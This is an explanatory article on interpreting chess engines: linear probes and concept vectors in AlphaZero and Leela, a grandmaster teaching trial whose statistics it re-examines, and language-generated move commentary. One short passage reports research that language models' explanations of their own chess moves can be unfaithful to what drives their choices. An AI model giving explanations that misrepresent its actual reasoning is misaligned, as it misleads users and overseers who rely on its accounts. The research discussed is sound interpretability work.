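Press and Golubev state that their score measures whether a motif separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. Stockfish's network may contain nothing that corresponds to "pieces stuck defending". BinProp would find the same motifs for any engine that gave the same scores and continuations.

For a player who wants to choose better moves, a reason that reliably predicts good positions is worth knowing wherever it came from, provided it is more than a side effect. Having both bishops, for example, might accompany an advantage that has another cause, and a player who went to great lengths to keep them would then gain little. The nearby negatives rule out some of these coincidences, but they can't prove that a motif causes the advantage.

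BinProp's reliance on Stockfish matters more to someone who suspects that the engine is wrong. Stockfish's evaluations determine which positions count as positives, so if it wrongly evaluates a fortress as a win, BinProp will look for motifs that fit the mistake. The resulting explanation could sound sensible and pass the test.

Language models that explain their own moves raise a similar doubt. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested such explanations on 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. When a model received a plausible explanation from a different puzzle, it gave the correct move a lower probability, so even irrelevant text influenced its choice. Parfenova concludes that fluent explanations are only limited evidence of faithful reasoning.

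Researchers have to look inside an engine's network to find out which ideas the engine itself uses. A concept vector in the network can represent an idea that nobody has named yet (see "Extracting unnamed ideas from AlphaZero").

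## Extracting unnamed ideas from AlphaZero

When AlphaZero's network evaluates a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. Nobody programmed ideas such as king safety into the network, but if it learned them by playing against itself, they should be detectable in the activations. Researchers first looked for ideas that chess players already had names for, and later for ideas that players might lack.

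### Reading known ideas with a probe

A linear probe predicts a fact about a position from the activations of one layer. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To build a probe for the bishop pair, a researcher labels thousands of positions 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 if not, then finds the weights that best reproduce the labels. This does not change the network. If the probe is also accurate on new positions, the layer holds the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

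McGrath and colleagues built probes for the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as mobility and king safety, and for 116 concepts they programmed themselves. Each probe learned from up to 100,000 positions from human games. For a concept with a numerical value c, they chose the weights w and a constant b to minimise the average of

(w·z + b − c)² + λ·Σ|wᵢ|

where z is the list of activations. The second term penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

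They probed every layer at many points during a million steps of training. Many concepts were hard to detect until about step 32,000. After that, the probes' accuracy rose from layer to layer and levelled off about halfway through the network. Probes that used the raw board or an untrained network did much worse, so training had made these concepts easier to detect. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) probed a version of AlphaZero for the board game Hex and added another control. It also trained probes on boards whose cells were all scrambled in the same way, and counted only the difference in accuracy between the two sets of probes.

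Even an accurate probe doesn't prove that the network uses a concept. McGrath and colleagues could read Stockfish's "imbalance" term, which scores combinations of pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers. But when they predicted AlphaZero's value output from several such terms, imbalance received almost no weight.

A probe can find only ideas that someone has already defined well enough to label, which is its main drawback for anyone hoping to learn something new from an engine. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) probed Go programs for terms from the comments on 10,000 annotated games, a wide vocabulary but one that people already use. McGrath and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels, but they could not explain most of the patterns it found in the later layers. They concluded that their concepts mainly described the earlier layers and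 that understanding the later ones would require new techniques.

### Human concepts in deeper layers

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens to human concepts in the later layers of a different engine, a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models. The engine plays without search. Its rating is about 2750 in standard chess, but it plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

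The researchers probed for six strategic concepts, using labelled positions from a standard test suite and 240 new Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. Players rated above 2200 labelled the new positions. In layers 2 to 5, the probes were typically right 70% to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Accuracy also fell when probes trained on standard chess were tested on the same concepts in Chess960. The table shows the results for the most accurate of three kinds of probe.

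| Concept | Tested on standard chess | Tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues summarise the fall in accuracy as 10–20%, but their own figures are smaller, ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe and averaging 7.6. They conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts, but a fall of this size supports the weaker claim that part of what the probes picked up was specific to standard chess. Probes trained only on Chess960 did even worse for several concepts, but they had very few positions to learn from.

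The decline in the deeper layers also has a more ordinary explanation than the "alien" thinking the researchers describe. Two of the three probes read only the activations the network uses to evaluate its chosen move. By the last layers, those activations may mostly represent how good the move is, because the network no longer needs the concepts that led to that evaluation. The study therefore shows that familiar ideas become harder to read in late layers, but not that unfamiliar ones replace them.

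### Finding an idea without a label

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) replaced the labels with AlphaZero's own choices. They reasoned that if AlphaZero prefers one continuation to another, some idea probably explains the preference, and that idea should show up more strongly in the activations along the preferred continuation. They looked for a concept vector, a direction in the activations that stands for one idea.

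*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers first searched for suitable positions. They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from varied openings. They then compared the final network with a version from earlier in its training that was 75 Elo points weaker, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 61% of the points. They kept the 3,974 positions in which the two versions preferred different moves. The weaker version was already far stronger than any human, so whatever separated the two was something AlphaZero learned late in training.

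A disagreement can also be arbitrary. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and examined its reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which experts consider two of Black's moves equally good. Two networks gave one move a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the other move a probability nearly as high. A change of preference during training could be arbitrary too.

The next step partly guards against this. For each position, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's tree search and took the continuation it chose, to a depth of five or ten plies. They contrasted it with inferior continuations from the same search. A line counted as inferior if its value was at least 0.20 lower on a scale from −1 to +1 (ten percentage points of expected result), or if the search had visited it clearly less often. In the deeper searches, some inferior lines followed the chosen line for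 a few plies before branching off.

The researchers then looked for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ = Σ|vᵢ|

subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t and j

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t plies into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the list at the same depth in an inferior line that branches off at ply j. The product v·z measures how strongly the idea is present, so the constraint requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the inferior one at every step. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's components makes v sparse (most components are zero), which reflects the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

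A small example shows how this works. Suppose a layer has only two activations and the lines are two plies long.

| Ply | Chosen line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (2, −1) |

The published constraint is flawed because a vector of zeros satisfies it and has the smallest possible size. Requiring the chosen line to score higher by at least 1 excludes that solution. The vector (1, 1) meets this requirement, with differences of 5 and 1 and a size of 2. The vector (0.5, 0) also meets it, with differences of 1.5 and 1, and has the minimum size, 0.5. Its second entry is zero because the second activation is higher in the chosen line at the first ply but lower at the second.

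The real problem is much less constrained. Layer 19, the last before the network divides into its policy and value outputs, has 16,384 activations, while the search from one position supplies at most a few dozen comparisons. Some vector will therefore almost always fit, whether or not it represents an idea. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, and they use later filters to remove them.

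### Testing whether ideas are linear

The method assumes that an idea corresponds to a single direction in the activations. Schut and colleagues tested this on ideas people already know. They used labelled positions to find a vector for each idea, then checked it on new positions. The table gives the share of new comparisons in layer 19 that were correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Known idea | Correct on new positions |
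|---|---|
| Presence of a particular piece | 99% |
| Strategic themes from the test suite | 92% |
| Terms from Stockfish's evaluation | 76% |

For the pieces, as few as ten examples were often enough. When the researchers shifted the activations slightly along the vector for a strategic theme, the network solved more of the puzzles on that theme. The improvement was larger for vectors that had done better on new positions. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone can give, because it shows that the vector affects which move AlphaZero chooses.

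The 92% and the low accuracy that Lomasov and colleagues found in late layers come from the same test suite but measure different things. Lomasov and colleagues separated positions with a concept from positions without it. For the strategic themes, Schut and colleagues separated good continuations from bad ones in positions that all had the same theme. A vector could pass this second test by detecting good play in general, without capturing the theme.

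The tests on known ideas make the assumption reasonable for many ideas, but they can't show how many unknown ones the method misses. The method would miss an idea that depends on a complicated combination of activations. A plan may also serve several ideas at once, in which case the method would merge them into one vector. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### Keeping the ideas that a weaker network can learn

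A vector is useful only if it applies to more than the position it came from. To check this, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, which are other positions from AlphaZero's games where the same vector scores the chosen line above an inferior one at every step. They randomly split these into a teaching set and a test set.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, the researchers picked the latest version that agreed with the final network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so that it could play chess but apparently lacked the idea. They trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on the teaching prototypes, by minimising

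Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

where π is a network's list of move probabilities, the sum runs over the positions x, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. They then counted how often student and teacher chose the same move in the test prototypes. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with the final network's probabilities as the target.

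In the reported examples, students learned much more from the prototypes than from random positions. AlphaZero needed 10,000 to 250,000 further training steps of self-play to match the teacher as often as a student did after 50 passes through a small set of prototypes. Students taught with prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions, which suggests some of what they learned was general chess skill.

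This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their rule for choosing the student, so it doesn't mean that 97.6% of the ideas were impossible to teach.

A network is a doubtful stand-in for a human student. It starts as an earlier copy of its teacher, with the same structure, and on each pass it receives the teacher's probability for every legal move, whereas a person sees a few diagrams and the best lines. The students in the reported examples were also weak, with only 16,000 training steps. In McGrath and colleagues' training run, a version at that stage lost all 100 games against one trained for twice as long. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who studied the games, found its grasp of material value crude. An idea that helps such a weak student may already be familiar to a grandmaster, and the student may be unable to learn more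 advanced ideas that a grandmaster could.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that teaching a network may differ inherently from teaching people. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test of human understanding: asking the person to predict whether the concept is present in a new position. Where nobody can check the answer, it suggests measuring whether the person's results improve, for example by a rise in their Elo rating.

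### Keeping the ideas that human games lack

The last filter is meant to remove ideas that people already use. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, then calculated the rank of each set of activations. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary, so it would be 1 if they all lay along one line.

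| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the network | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23, in the policy output | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than human games. The researchers treat the number of directions, called the rank, as a rough indication of the number of concepts, so they searched for new ideas in layers 19 and 23.

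They then gave each concept vector a novelty score. They summarised each set of games by its main directions, u₁ to uₖ, and measured how well a weighted sum of these could reproduce the vector:

novelty = min ‖v − Σβᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖v − Σγᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

The weights β and γ are the values that minimize each error. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduce the vector better than those from the human games. For the vector (0.5, 0) from the earlier example, if the human games supply the single direction (0.6, 0.8) and AlphaZero's games supply (0.8, 0.6), the smallest errors are 0.16 and 0.09, respectively. The novelty score is therefore 0.07, and the vector passes.

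Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had survived the teaching stage. About 24 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive the teaching stage, and 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

This is the weakest part of the argument. The network learned entirely from AlphaZero's games, so its layers may simply distinguish more finely among positions like those it trained on. That could raise the rank for those games even if they contained no idea unknown to people. The concept vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which gives those games an advantage in a test of how well they reproduce the vectors.

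Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank than human games at the input, so a greater variety of boards doesn't explain the difference. But input rank is a crude measure of variety. Two sets of games can put the same pieces on the same squares equally often even if one set combines them in much stranger ways. A useful control would be to repeat the calculation with games by a weaker engine that also plays unlike humans. If those games also had a higher rank than grandmasters' games, the extra directions would reflect an unusual style of play rather than superior knowledge.

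The filter also compares only games, so it may count an idea as new when grandmasters already understand it but avoid it because it is too risky to play with limited time. Schut and colleagues recognise that novelty is partly subjective, since a new concept may be an unusual use of familiar ones.

### What the surviving ideas look like

The vectors have no names or descriptions, but a person can look at the prototypes, each with AlphaZero's chosen line. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers describe this as the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They loosely describe the concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

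To interpret the vectors, Schut and colleagues calculated which concepts, including known ones, tended to appear in the same positions. One of AlphaZero's concepts was linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. They checked the links by teaching students one concept and testing them on others, and the students did better on linked concepts than on unlinked ones. But 29% of all possible links were present, so a single link is weak evidence of what a vector means. The researchers had also discarded 580 of 1,371 concepts beforehand because they were almost perfectly correlated with others, so there were far fewer separate ideas than vectors.

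A position can pass the filters and still make a poor puzzle. Before using any prototypes with people, the researchers checked AlphaZero's evaluations by having it play the positions out. They removed positions with a known theoretical solution and those where the evaluation changed abruptly along the line. One drawn endgame still got through, although several moves were equally good and the chosen move illustrated no particular idea. The remaining prototypes became the puzzles for a trial with four grandmasters (see "Teaching the extracted ideas to grandmasters").

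### Later work on Leela

AlphaZero's network is not public, so later researchers have mostly used Leela Chess Zero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that Leela's network, without any search, sometimes represents later moves of the best line, and that interfering with these representations changes the move the network recommends. This supports the idea that the activations contain plans.

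*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) is the closest successor to Schut and colleagues' method. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. It needs no labels and finds many features at once instead of solving a separate problem for each. Poupart trained one on pairs of good and inferior continuations and encouraged some of its features to capture the differences within each pair.

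A linear probe that used all the features to tell good continuations from inferior ones achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.58. Guessing would give about 0.50. The features that Poupart interpreted were hand-picked and seemed to represent familiar ideas, such as a piece's safety or a threat by a rook. If good play in general is this hard to detect with a linear probe, the vectors for strategic themes behind the earlier 92% probably captured something more specific, though the comparison is between different networks.

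Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down every layer of a recent Leela network into features. To interpret a feature, they looked at the squares where it was most active, proposed a rule, and tested the rule on many positions. One feature was active on every enemy knight and nowhere else. The rules fit tactical features less well. When a feature for checkmate threats by the enemy queen was active, its rule held 67% of the time, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases that fit the rule. Three players rated the features of one type 4.15 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

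Lin and colleagues also traced one of the network's mistakes to its source. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Without search, the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture. When they switched off the feature that registered White's pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. They concluded that the network had placed too much weight on defence.

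In the same position, the queen can safely capture on h7 only because a bishop on d3 protects it there, and the information about the bishop was spread over layers 1, 7 and 8. A method that searches for concept vectors one layer at a time could miss an idea stored this way or capture only part of it.

Other researchers have extracted features from models that predict human moves. Monroe and colleagues found 8,192 features in Maia-3 and described them as highly interpretable after inspecting a sample from each layer. *Playing Dumb* checked features from Maia-2 against 93 labelled chess concepts. Such features might show what players at a given level notice, but a network trained to imitate people is unlikely to yield ideas that people lack.

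Even when a method needs no labels, someone still has to work out what each feature means. Lin and colleagues could not interpret some of Leela's features, and language models did not reliably interpret them either. The researchers could confirm only the features that fitted a rule they had written, so these were again ideas that people could already express. They did not try to teach any features to players. Press and Golubev's motifs are readable from the start, but they may not match anything in the engine's network.

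## Teaching the extracted ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues turned the concept vectors that passed both filters into puzzles for four of the world's best players, each of whom has won a world championship title. A Lichess blog post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The researchers don't reveal which player got which result.

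Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's chosen lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the rounds before and after the teaching. The players never saw a label or description of the concepts. Each player had a different set of concepts, so the trial covered 13 in all.

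An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

All four players improved, but the first accounts for five of the 11 extra solutions. The other three went from solving 33% of the puzzles to 49%. The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right if the last stage had contained 16 puzzles.

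### One concept in two positions

In one puzzle, White is choosing its ninth move. The grandmaster chose bishop to e3 (9.Be3 in chess notation), a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero chose bishop to g5 instead. Black then moves a pawn from h7 to h6 to drive the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. Each side has spent one extra move, so the only difference from the grandmaster's line is that Black's pawn is now on h6.

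That difference decides whether a queen sacrifice works a few moves later:

1. Black castles. White's knight captures a knight on d4, a black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes the pawn.
2. Black's other knight jumps to g4, which opens a bishop's line of attack on the queen.
3. White ignores the threat and captures the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop on e3 takes that bishop.

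White has given up a queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six, plus the pawn on d4. The black king is vulnerable and White stands better with Black's pawn on h6, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7. The blog post describes another benefit for White of having the pawn on h6. After the immediate 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights on f3 and prepare to advance the f-pawn, with a good position, but that advance is less effective once the h-pawn has moved.

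Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White's queen makes a modest move to d2, and five moves later White sacrifices the b-pawn, even though it shields White's king on b1. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and called the pawn advance "not natural" after seeing the solution. On this concept, the player improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals, often by placing the pieces better. They admit that it isn't obvious what unites the two positions. Their description is broad enough to fit thousands of master games, and it wouldn't lead anyone to move the bishop to g5.

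The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues mention uneven puzzle difficulty, concepts that are hard to teach and overthinking as possible reasons for the lack of improvement on some concepts. The scoring may also have contributed, because in the drawn endgame that the selection failed to exclude, a player could choose an equally good move and get no credit. Because the individual answers are private, outsiders can't tell which of these explanations applies to the concepts that nobody learned.

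### Other explanations for the improvement

The human trial had no control group. The players might have done better on the second set of puzzles even without seeing AlphaZero's lines, because they had warmed up or become used to the format. When the researchers taught weaker versions of AlphaZero, they guarded against a similar problem by training other copies on random positions.

The random draw prevents a systematic difference in difficulty between the two sets, but with only four puzzles per concept at each stage, luck has a large effect on the scores. If a player had a 35% chance of solving any puzzle and learned nothing, their scores on two sets of four would still typically differ by about 1.3 puzzles.

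More worryingly, the players may have learned to expect strange moves. The puzzles came from positions where even a slightly weaker AlphaZero preferred a different move, so the answers were often surprising. After studying a dozen puzzles, a grandmaster might distrust the natural move and look for an odd one. In the first example, a player with that habit could choose bishop to g5 without understanding the queen sacrifice.

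Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, known as priming. They reply that top players routinely search for unobvious ideas, so a set of surprising solutions should influence them less than it would weaker players. This is plausible but not very reassuring, because even with that habit, these players had found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the first puzzles. A hint about what kind of move to look for could still have helped them considerably.

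The blog post raises a different doubt, which is that grandmasters often know an idea and see it in a position but reject the move because they overlook something in the variations. Every grandmaster knows about provoking a pawn weakness. But to prefer moving the bishop to g5, a player must also see that the queen sacrifice works with the pawn on h6 but not on h7. On this view, AlphaZero found the move through better calculation rather than a new concept.

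A difference in calculating ability can't by itself explain why the scores rose, since nobody becomes much better at calculating by studying a dozen puzzles. But it could combine with priming, because a player who has just seen a queen sacrifice work may follow such lines further before rejecting them. This would be a useful lesson, but much more general than 13 separate concepts.

### The standard error

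Schut and colleagues report that the players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after the teaching, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the result statistically significant. The standard error measures how far an average might differ from the true value by chance. The printed standard error can't be right, given the paper's other numbers.

The total gain was 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, which gives the average of 0.85. Two concepts declined, by at least one puzzle each, so the eight that improved must have gained at least 13 puzzles between them. The standard error is smallest when these gains are as even as possible, with five concepts gaining two puzzles and three gaining one. The squared differences from the average then add up to 15.7, and

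standard error = √(15.7 / (13 × 12)) = 0.32

Any other combination of changes that fits the published counts gives a larger value. The paper may have printed the square of the standard error by mistake, since 0.35² is 0.12, but this is only a guess.

| Standard error | Average gain divided by standard error | 95% confidence interval for the gain per concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12, as printed | 7.1 | 0.6 to 1.1 puzzles |
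| 0.32, the smallest possible | 2.7 | 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles |

With the smallest possible standard error, the improvement is significant at the usual 5% level. It stops being significant once the standard error reaches about 0.39, which the published counts allow. The standard error would be about 0.44, for example, if one concept gained four puzzles, another three, a third two and the other five one each, while the two that declined lost three puzzles between them. A simpler test counts only how many concepts improved and how many declined. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, would occur about 11% of the time.

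The evidence of improvement looked overwhelming before the correction but is only moderate after it. The players probably did get better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but the size of the gain is very uncertain, and no standard error could show that the concepts caused it. Schut and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and ask for a larger study.

### A trial that could settle the question

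A better trial would teach each player some concepts and withhold others. Every player would try puzzles for six concepts, study AlphaZero's lines for three of them, and then try new puzzles for all six. Half the players would study one set of three, and the other half would study the remaining three. Warming up, getting used to the format and expecting strange moves should raise scores on all six concepts. If the players also learned the ideas, they should improve more on the three they studied.

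The test should also include positions where the natural move is best, because a player who has merely learned to prefer odd moves would do worse on these. An independent engine could grade each answer by how much worse it is than the best move, so that a good alternative to AlphaZero's move earns credit. A second test a few weeks later would show whether any improvement lasted.

The size of trial needed depends on how much of the 22-point gain came from the concepts. If all of it did, the players would score about 25% on untaught concepts and 47% on taught ones. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 70 test puzzles of each kind, or about six players solving 12 of each. If half the gain came from general effects, the untaught score would be 36%, and the trial would need about 310 puzzles of each kind and 26 players. These estimates treat every puzzle as independent,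 so the trial would actually need somewhat more puzzles and players.

There aren't 26 world champions available, but ordinary grandmasters could answer the question of whether the ideas can be taught. The champions were necessary for a different reason: if they already know an idea, it isn't new. Schut and colleagues warn that players outside the very top may need some other form of teaching than bare examples. (The section "Fitting the advice to novices and experts" covers trials with ordinary players.)

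They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. A grandmaster who preferred bishop to e3 could then find out why it was worse. Go professionals already study with programs this way, but the grandmasters had only a fixed set of lines and limited time.

No one appears to have repeated the trial. Later work has mostly addressed how to describe such ideas, a problem the trial avoided.

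### Teaching by example

The extracted ideas came without descriptions, so Schut and colleagues taught them through puzzles. Chess coaches already teach this way, giving students several puzzles on one theme. Examples also avoid a risk of written explanations, which use existing words and so tend to make an unfamiliar idea look like a familiar one.

But a player who has learned only from examples can't easily tell where the idea stops applying. Two grandmasters could study the same puzzles, learn different lessons and have no way of noticing. An idea without a name is also hard to discuss or look up later.

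Some of AlphaZero's ideas do have names. Press and Golubev mention the "march of the rook's pawn", which Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan described in their 2019 book on AlphaZero's games. When the opponent has castled kingside, AlphaZero often advances its h-pawn to h6 to restrict the king's movement. A club player can understand this plan and try it in the next game.

This shows that ordinary chess vocabulary can be enough, but not that it always is. Sadler and Regan found the pattern by reading games, a method that favors patterns people can already describe. Schut and colleagues searched the network's activations to avoid that bias, so their concepts are unsurprisingly harder to put into words.

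### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need new words for the concepts they find in machines. (Kim also worked on the grandmaster trial.) Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where the two seem to share a concept. A network may have a concept close to "king safety" that differs from what players mean by the term. If researchers use the familiar name, they are likely to overlook the differences. An unfamiliar word reminds them that there is more to investigate.

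A good word also has a useful level of detail. A complete record of the network's calculations is too detailed to help anyone, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too general to help a player choose a move. Chess terms such as "fork" and "pin" are between these extremes. Players can apply them to many positions, combine them with other words and discuss a game without explaining each idea.

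Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing language is enough. They concede that a long description might be possible for any concept, but reply that communication becomes too cumbersome when a word is missing. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". To the objection that the gap will close by itself as AI improves, they answer that systems which surpass people are likely to widen it.

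The argument for brevity is convincing, but it concerns ideas that people already understand. Chess players learn what a fork is by seeing a knight attack two pieces at once, and the name then helps them remember the pattern and recognise it elsewhere. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They also cite the grandmaster trial as a success, although whatever the players learned there, they learned without any new words.

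A small change to the trial could test whether names help. One group would see the puzzles unlabelled, as the grandmasters did. A second would see each puzzle marked with a meaningless name for its concept, which would reveal nothing about the solution but would let players compare positions that share a concept. A third group could get both the name and a written description. If the second group did no better than the first, an unexplained name would be of little use to a learner.

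### New words in language models

So far the researchers have tested the proposal on language models. They add a word to the model's vocabulary and adjust only the list of numbers that represents it, using examples of the responses the word should produce. In one test, Google's model Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It chose 5 or 7 so often that even with 100 attempts it had only about a 20% chance of guessing correctly. Adding a word trained to produce varied answers raised that chance substantially.

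Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask Gemma what such words meant. They trained words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, then replaced each word with Gemma's description of it and measured whether Gemma's behaviour changed in the same way. On average, the words produced 92% of the intended change. Full descriptions, which another model summarised from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, produced 83%, and the best single-word synonyms produced 39%.

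This is a promising way to get a description of something a network has learned, but relying on it is risky because a description that works for a machine can mean nothing to a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini, a larger Google model, yet few people would guess that it meant "brief".

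The researchers also compared new words with examples placed directly in the prompt. For short answers, the examples worked better, succeeding 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the new word. For a much harder concept, answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, the new word succeeded 67% of the time and the examples 28%. But each prompt contained only five examples, while the new words were trained on a whole training set. We can infer little from this about teaching a grandmaster, who can study a position for an hour and compare it with decades of experience.

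AlphaZero doesn't produce text, so it can't answer a questionnaire. Some newer systems can give reasons in English, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests this could speed up human learning. The test Hewitt and colleagues used on Gemma would also work with chess players. A researcher could give a grandmaster the description of a concept, without examples, and count how often the player finds AlphaZero's move in new positions.

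## Putting an engine's plan into words

The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' trial had to work out AlphaZero's ideas from moves alone. Most players would rather read the ideas in words. A program that writes these explanations relies on an engine for its chess analysis, so its designers have to decide how much of that analysis to give it, and in what form. They also need a way to judge the explanations.

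### From forum comments to named concepts

The earliest automatic commentary programs filled in hand-written templates, which were precise but repetitive. In *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network on comments by ordinary players. They collected 298,008 moves from 11,578 games that members of the GameKnot forum had annotated. The network wrote each comment from details of the move, the threats to and from the moved piece, and Stockfish's scores before and after the move.

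About 31% of the forum's comments described the move, and another 31% gave the plan behind it. Only 8% judged the move's quality, and 4% compared it with alternatives. The rest discussed the state of the game or had little to do with the position. Jhamtani and colleagues trained the network only on descriptions, judgments of quality and comparisons, because they expected the other comments to vary too much for it to reproduce. So it never learned to explain plans, which learners probably need most. People rated its descriptions about as correct and fluent as the forum's, but a description such as "an attack on the queen" mostly repeats what is on the board.

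The automatic grading was also weak. It used BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a generated comment shares with a human one. For comments on a move's quality, the templates scored 16.2 and the network at best 16.9. A correct comment worded differently from the human one gets a low BLEU score, and a comment that names the wrong side as winning can still score well.

Zang, Yu and Wan (2019), in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, used a neural engine in the commentary program and added planning to the types of comment it attempted. Large language models later made fluent prose easy to produce, and the main difficulty became getting the chess right. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, used concept vectors from Leela's network to tell OpenAI's GPT-4o which familiar ideas, such as king safety, mattered in a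 position. Five strong players judged the comments. The average rating for correctness was 0.36 for GPT-4o alone, 0.43 when it also had the engine's output, and 0.60 when it had the concepts as well. (The section "Checking explanations for errors and omissions" covers the remaining mistakes.)

All these programs comment on a move that someone has already chosen. A player in the middle of a game also needs to know what to do next, including when the opponent does something unexpected.

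### Writing from a strategy tree

Cui and colleagues designed their method for this purpose. They first build a strategy tree using Stockfish, which chooses the player's move, lists the opponent's three best replies, chooses an answer to each, and repeats this until the end of the puzzle. The tree has seven moves for a three-ply puzzle and 25 for a five-ply puzzle. Including all of the opponent's replies, about 35 per turn, would increase the five-ply tree to roughly 2,500 moves.

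A language model then receives the position and the tree, with a request for a short description that another player could follow. In one puzzle, the plan starts with Black's king capturing a rook on d6. The text then covers three replies:

- If White exchanges queens on b6, Black recaptures with the a-pawn.
- If White's bishop takes the knight on c6, Black's queen takes White's queen.
- If White's knight gives check on e8, a rook captures it.

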